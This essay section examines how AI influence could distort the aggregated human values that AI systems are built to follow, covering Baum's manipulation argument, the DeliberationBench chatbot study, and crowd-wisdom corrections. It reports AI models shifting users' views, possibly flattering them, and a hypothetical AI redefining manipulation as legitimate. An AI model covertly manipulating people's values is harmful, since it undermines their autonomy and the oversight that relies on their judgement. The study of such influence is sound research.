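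Some of these methods change the average without changing anyone's mind. In the example of ten people, the average would rise from 40.5 to 47.25 if the people who answered 12 and 15 could no longer take part.

In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a very powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, while another invests in weapons. The second country then kills the first country's whole population, and the AI serves the killers. A rule that counts only living people permits this. Baum argues that past violence has already biased the average in the same way. Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations, and without genocide they would make up a larger share of humanity.

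Television, feeds and chatbots can all change the values that a system measures. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values in a direction the person acting wants. This includes both propaganda and philosophy lectures, and he thinks ethics teaching and open argument are good. Designers therefore need a standard for separating good manipulation from bad.

Designers can't use the combined values to set the standard for telling corruption from learning, because that standard affects what the combined values are. Suppose a campaign has raised support for some value from 30% to 60%, and the designers ask the public whether the campaign was legitimate. Most of the people it won over will probably approve, so the campaign may get a majority that it wouldn't have had before it began. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in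 which an AI changes people's ideas about manipulation until they accept covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

Baum offers three grounds on which to judge a manipulation:

- An existing democratic process, such as a law, supports or forbids it.
- It improves or damages the way the system decides who counts, learns their values or combines them.
- An ethical theory that doesn't depend on people's combined values approves or condemns it.

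Women's suffrage was a good manipulation because it corrected whose values counted. Killing opponents is illegal in most places, but under a dictatorship whose laws weren't made democratically, and with a system that ignores the values of the dead, only an independent ethical theory would give grounds to condemn it. Baum concludes that AI ethics shouldn't rely on combined values alone.

His argument is about logic and doesn't show how often anyone would attempt such manipulation. He notes that few such AI systems exist and that researchers use them mainly for experiments. His definition also requires somebody who wants the result, so it excludes a default lean that nobody planned. The circularity still applies to such a lean, because people who have absorbed it will judge it by values it helped shape.

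Despite this argument, public opinion can be a useful guide. People can agree on fair ways of changing minds before they know how their own minds will change, much as opponents in a trial can accept the same rules of evidence.

### What people would have valued without AI

One possible baseline is what people would have valued if AI had never influenced them. If researchers knew this, they could compare it with what people value now. In a short experiment, a control group gives a rough estimate of it. There is no control group for a whole society over several decades, and the baseline becomes harder to infer every year.

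AI changes attitudes even when nobody intends it to. The existence of chess programs has changed how people play chess and what they think of the game. It doesn't help much to ask what people would value if AI systems took care not to influence anyone, because any useful system affects its users and there are many ways of being careful. Asking what they would value if humanity had banned AI raises a different problem, because a humanity that agreed to a ban would probably be unusually cautious about other things too.

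Someone could try to simulate how the society would have developed without AI, but small errors in predicting a culture tend to grow. Suppose the simulation is off by 1 point today and its error doubles every five years. After 20 years it is off by 16 points, which could be far more than the shift it is supposed to detect. The simulation would probably also need AI, whose own bias could enter the baseline.

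Some influences cause damage that people can recognize without a baseline, such as a false belief, a crippling fear or an addiction. A rule against causing such damage would stop the crudest kinds of value corruption. But people raised in different cultures, with different teachers and stories, come to value different things without being harmed. Every upbringing involves influence, so there is no neutral one to compare the others with.

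### Deliberative polls as a standard

People who disagree about which direction their views should move may still agree on a good way for views to change. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views and answer the survey again. The change in their answers suggests what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

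Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants, and chose 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half of the topics were political, such as tax, voting rules and fossil fuels, and half concerned how AI chatbots should behave. One proposal was to tax investment gains the same way as wages, and another was to limit chatbots to friendship rather than romance.

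They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to one topic and one of six models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

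To measure the models' ordinary influence, the researchers gave them almost no instructions. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only instruction in the political and chatbot discussions was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Participants could send a prewritten opening message asking the model to be a discussion partner, or edit it first. They sent 6.6 messages on average over about ten minutes.

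About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages include movement in either direction, so they are larger than the change in the average opinion. They also include the ordinary variation in people's answers when they answer the same question twice.

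For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the change in average opinion after the conversations with the change in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated for the political proposals and for those about chatbots. Without a real link, correlations this strong would appear by chance about 2% and 1% of the time, respectively. The control group's opinions showed no such correlation, so the influence came from discussing the topic, not merely from using a chatbot or thinking about the question.

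The result is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't reveal whether the conversations shifted support for every proposal by the same amount. Suppose support for three proposals changed by +1, 0 and −1 points in the polls, and by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5 after the conversations. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, although the conversations left people half a point too favourable to every proposal. This is a realistic worry, because the models in the Swedish study seemed inclined to argue for whatever proposal the user named. A correlation also doesn't show that the changes are the same size.

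The standard deviation of people's ratings, which measures how much they differ, fell by 0.13 points after the deliberative polls but rose after the conversations with AI, by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise was not quite significantly larger than in the control group, so some of it may come from answering the questions twice. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations.

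Opinions therefore moved in much the same direction as in the polls but didn't converge. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a model may flatter its users, whereas citizens in a discussion group would disagree with one another. They didn't test this explanation.

The models differed little in how they influenced participants. Of the 12 topics, only emissions targets showed a significant difference between models, and with 12 tests, that one could be due to chance. This adds to the evidence that models from different companies push people in similar directions. Participants did notice differences in style, rating DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities.

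Hewitt and colleagues list several limits to the method:

- Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely free of bias.
- Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and other traditions may have different ideas of good influence. All the data came from Americans.
- Polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.
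- A model could improve people's views in a way that a deliberative poll would not, and the method would count that against it.

They also warn companies against training models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same change in another way, such as by arguing unfairly for conclusions that deliberation happened to support.

Deliberative polling has Baum's problem too. Choosing it as the standard is a judgement about values, though perhaps one that more people would accept than a judgement about abortion or tax. Participants also bring what they have learned from television, feeds and AI assistants. A poll can correct a distortion if the briefing materials or other participants supply what people were missing. But if everyone in the room, including the experts, shares the distortion, nobody may raise it.

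### Going back to an earlier date

A simpler remedy is to use the values people held before the influence began. For instance, an AI might follow surveys taken before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Such records exist for the past but not for an imagined world without AI.

But the same records also preserve earlier distortions. By 2022, Fox News had been on the air for 26 years and social media had ranked people's feeds for more than a decade. Freezing a system's values at an earlier date would avoid these influences but bring back older ones, such as those of a society in which women could not vote.

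People's past views also offer little guidance on new questions. Few people in 2022 had thought about whether it is wrong to delete an AI companion that someone loves, so an AI would have to infer an answer from their other views. More such questions would arise as technology changes.

Averaging people's views over a long period delays a shift but doesn't prevent it. If an influence moves those views by 1 point a year, an AI that follows the average of the past 20 years will end up about 10 points behind, but it will still move by 1 point a year. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would dilute recent influences much more, but most of those people lived before modern science, and many lived in societies that accepted slavery.

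Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes a version of this difficulty in one person's life. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child would normally consult their own values, but if becoming a parent will change those values, it isn't clear whether they should use their current values or their later ones. Few people would always choose the earlier values, since that would mean ignoring everything they learn from the experience.

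An AI could instead stay near the old values without being tied to them, roughly as the penalty did in Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender. Such a penalty discourages good and bad changes alike, so whoever sets its strength has to guess which are more common.

### Comparing people who use AI with people who do not

If AI has shifted its users' values, people who don't use it might show what those values would otherwise have been. The comparison is biased when users influence non-users, a spillover that also weakens trials of social media feeds.

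Suppose that, over several years, users move 6 points in some direction and non-users move 2. One of the non-users' points comes from causes unrelated to AI that affect everyone equally, and the other comes from contact with users.

| Source of the change | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Causes unrelated to AI | 1 | 1 |
| AI, directly or through other people | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 |

If AI has moved its users' answers by 5 points and non-users' answers by 1, the gap between the groups is 4 points. If half the population uses AI, the average has moved by 3 points (half of 5 plus half of 1). An analyst who subtracted the 4-point gap from every user's answer would lower the average by only 2 points, leaving the 1-point shift that users and non-users share.

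As spillover increases, the gap reveals less. In the simple version of the editing model, it is zero however large the shift.

Researchers could estimate the spillover by comparing non-users who live among many users with non-users who live among few. In the example, the first group would have moved by 2 points and the second by little more than 1. This works only if the places are otherwise similar. Online contact also weakens the comparison, because someone in a village with no chatbot users may still spend hours reading posts that AI has edited.

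Non-users are also becoming fewer and less typical. About half of American adults used a chatbot by February 2026, and many others read AI summaries in search results. The people who still avoid AI in ten years may do so for religious or political reasons, in which case their values would differ from other people's even if AI had no influence.

### Groups with separate information

Another approach is to look for agreement between groups that have had little contact. If two groups on different continents, with different religions, television and schools, both condemn cruelty to children, a shared broadcaster can't be the reason. An AI could give more weight to values that such groups share, or average the groups so that their separate distortions cancel out.

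Suppose ten groups of equal size each have their own sources of information, which typically push a group's members 10 points in a direction unrelated to the other groups' errors. The typical error of the overall average is then 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. If the groups begin to share some sources, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.7 independent groups and the typical error rises to about 6 points. If they all come to rely on the same assistant for everything, it rises to 10 points.

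People's sources already overlap a good deal because so many people use the same few AI assistants. The modest divergence between countries in the World Values Survey is more encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that their sources are separate, since two countries can respond to the same influence by different amounts.

The most separate groups are often small, so they hardly affect an average of individuals. If one group contains 91% of people and nine others contain 1% each, the typical error of the ordinary average is about 9.1 points, little better than the large group's own. Weighting each group equally brings the error back to 3.2, but one member of a small group then counts as much as 91 members of the large one. Equal weighting also gives people a reason to split or merge groups for their own advantage, which is Baum's gerrymandering problem.

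Deliberately keeping groups apart would protect them from a shared distortion, but it would cut them off from each other's discoveries and arguments. Many people would also object to a government or company deciding what they could read to keep their opinions useful to an averaging system.

Even fully separate groups share a biology. If natural selection gave all humans a misleading intuition, such as that strangers matter less than they do, the groups would tend to agree on it, and their agreement would make it seem better supported than it is.

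### Asking people to predict one another

Researchers who study the wisdom of crowds have found ways to correct for shared information without keeping people apart. They ask people both what they think and what they expect others to answer.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most said yes because they knew Philadelphia is a large historic city. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The paper's rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Here that was "no", because the share who said yes was smaller than the average prediction.

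A simplified model of two questions illustrates why this should work. One of the questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, everyone knows how many people would say yes if the answer were yes, and how many would say yes if it were no, but not which answer is correct.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
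| Yes votes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Answer that beats the prediction | No | Yes |

The two questions get identical votes and, in the model, identical confidence, with yes voters 67% sure and no voters 83% sure. No method that used only votes and confidence could get both right, but voters' predictions of the vote differ between the questions. Each voter is unsure which situation is the real one, so the predictions fall between the two possible vote shares, and the correct answer gets a larger share than predicted.

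Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The artworks show how it corrects for shared knowledge. Everyone knows that expensive art is rare, so each person hesitates to call a work expensive, and majority voting counts that same hesitation once per voter. Individual art professionals recognized a $100,000 work as expensive about 30% of the time, but a majority of them did so only about 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

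Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* develops a similar correction for numerical estimates, called pivoting. Suppose the true value is 50, and everyone has read the same misleading report that puts it at 70. Each person also has private evidence that is right on average, and gives the report and the evidence equal weight, so the average answer is 60. People know that everyone has read the report, so they expect others' answers to be closer to it than their own, and their average guess of the others' answers is 65. Because that guess is higher than the average answer, we can tell that the report pulled the answers upward.

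The simplest form of pivoting moves the average away from the guesses by the size of the gap, from 60 to 55, which removes half the error. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction, and in this example moving by twice the gap would give exactly 50. Palley and Soll tested their method on estimates of how often a biased coin lands heads, and it helped most when the true figure was near one half.

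These methods are the only remedies here that researchers have tested against correct answers, so their success is evidence that they work for questions of fact. Prelec and colleagues suggest also using theirs to judge artistic merit and to answer questions that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But the method is guaranteed only to find the best answer given the evidence people have. As the researchers acknowledge, that answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

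With values, the predictions may also mislead. Suppose an AI model has moved everyone's answer from 40 to 45 without their noticing, as the biased writing assistants did with many of their users. If people expect others to think as they do, they guess 45, which matches the average answer, so pivoting does nothing. If they remember how people used to answer, they guess 40, and pivoting moves the average from 45 to 50, doubling the distortion. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer fails in the same way, since any newly spread opinion is more popular than people expect.

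The opposite can happen too. The Rwandan radio soap opera changed listeners' ideas of what others approve of more than it changed their own beliefs. If people still answer 40 but think everyone else now says 50, pivoting moves a correct average down to 30. These methods work only if people know which information they share and have some undistorted evidence of their own. The first condition fails when nobody notices an influence, and it isn't clear what would count as private evidence that one's own values are wrong.

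### Extrapolating from today's values

Baum suggests that a system based on coherent extrapolated volition may not be vulnerable to attempts to change people's current values, though it may face other kinds of manipulation. The first claim holds only if reflection that starts from distorted values ends at the same values as reflection that starts from undistorted ones.

Suppose a shared influence has moved everyone 5 points from the views they would reach after full reflection, and each stage of reflection removes a fifth of the remaining distortion. After ten stages, about half a point is left. But an influence can also change how people reflect. If it has taught them to distrust opposing arguments, each stage might instead increase the distortion by a tenth, and after ten stages the distortion would be about 13 points.

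The wish to be a better person can be distorted in the same way. A member of a sect that treats doubt as a sin may sincerely want to doubt less. An AI that extrapolated him into the person he wishes he were would strengthen his belief, while one that extrapolated him into someone who knew more might weaken it. Yudkowsky's proposal includes both steps, and the result could depend on how they are combined. Someone has to choose how to combine them, and Baum says that kind of decision can't be settled by aggregation.

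The evidence on whether reflection undoes influence is mixed. The deliberative polls suggest that people change their minds when they get balanced information and time to discuss it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift in their views. Those people had only a few minutes to reflect, and an ideal reflector would have far longer. But extrapolation corrects a distortion only if people would reject the distortion on learning how it arose, and no experiment has tested this for influences people grew up with.

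An AI could also keep accepting corrections to its picture of human values. Unlike freezing that picture, this would not make today's mistakes permanent. But the people correcting it would have the same distorted values, so corrections would help only if people were, on the whole, more likely to notice an error than to add one.

### Limiting what the average decides

Baum suggests, among other things, relying less on combined values. An AI could follow an ethical theory that gives no weight to what people value, such as a form of utilitarianism that aims to maximize happiness. Changing people's opinions would then not change its goal. Or it could mainly pursue people's wellbeing and follow their combined values wherever this doesn't reduce wellbeing much.

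In a hybrid, a shared distortion could still change many decisions, but the wellbeing test would limit the damage. If a campaign persuaded 90% of people that some minority deserved to suffer, a system that served the average would help make that minority suffer. The hybrid would refuse, because the suffering would greatly reduce total wellbeing. It would still follow the distorted values on questions where little wellbeing is at stake, such as how a town should look.

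The limit is only as good as the theory behind it. The designers who choose the theory have been exposed to the same influences as everyone else, and Baum notes that they may choose an option for selfish reasons and then defend it on ethical grounds. Someone could also manipulate a system that maximizes happiness by changing beings' capacity for happiness instead of their opinions. People who disagree with the theory could not outvote it, so it would be imposed on them, which serving everyone's combined values was meant to avoid.
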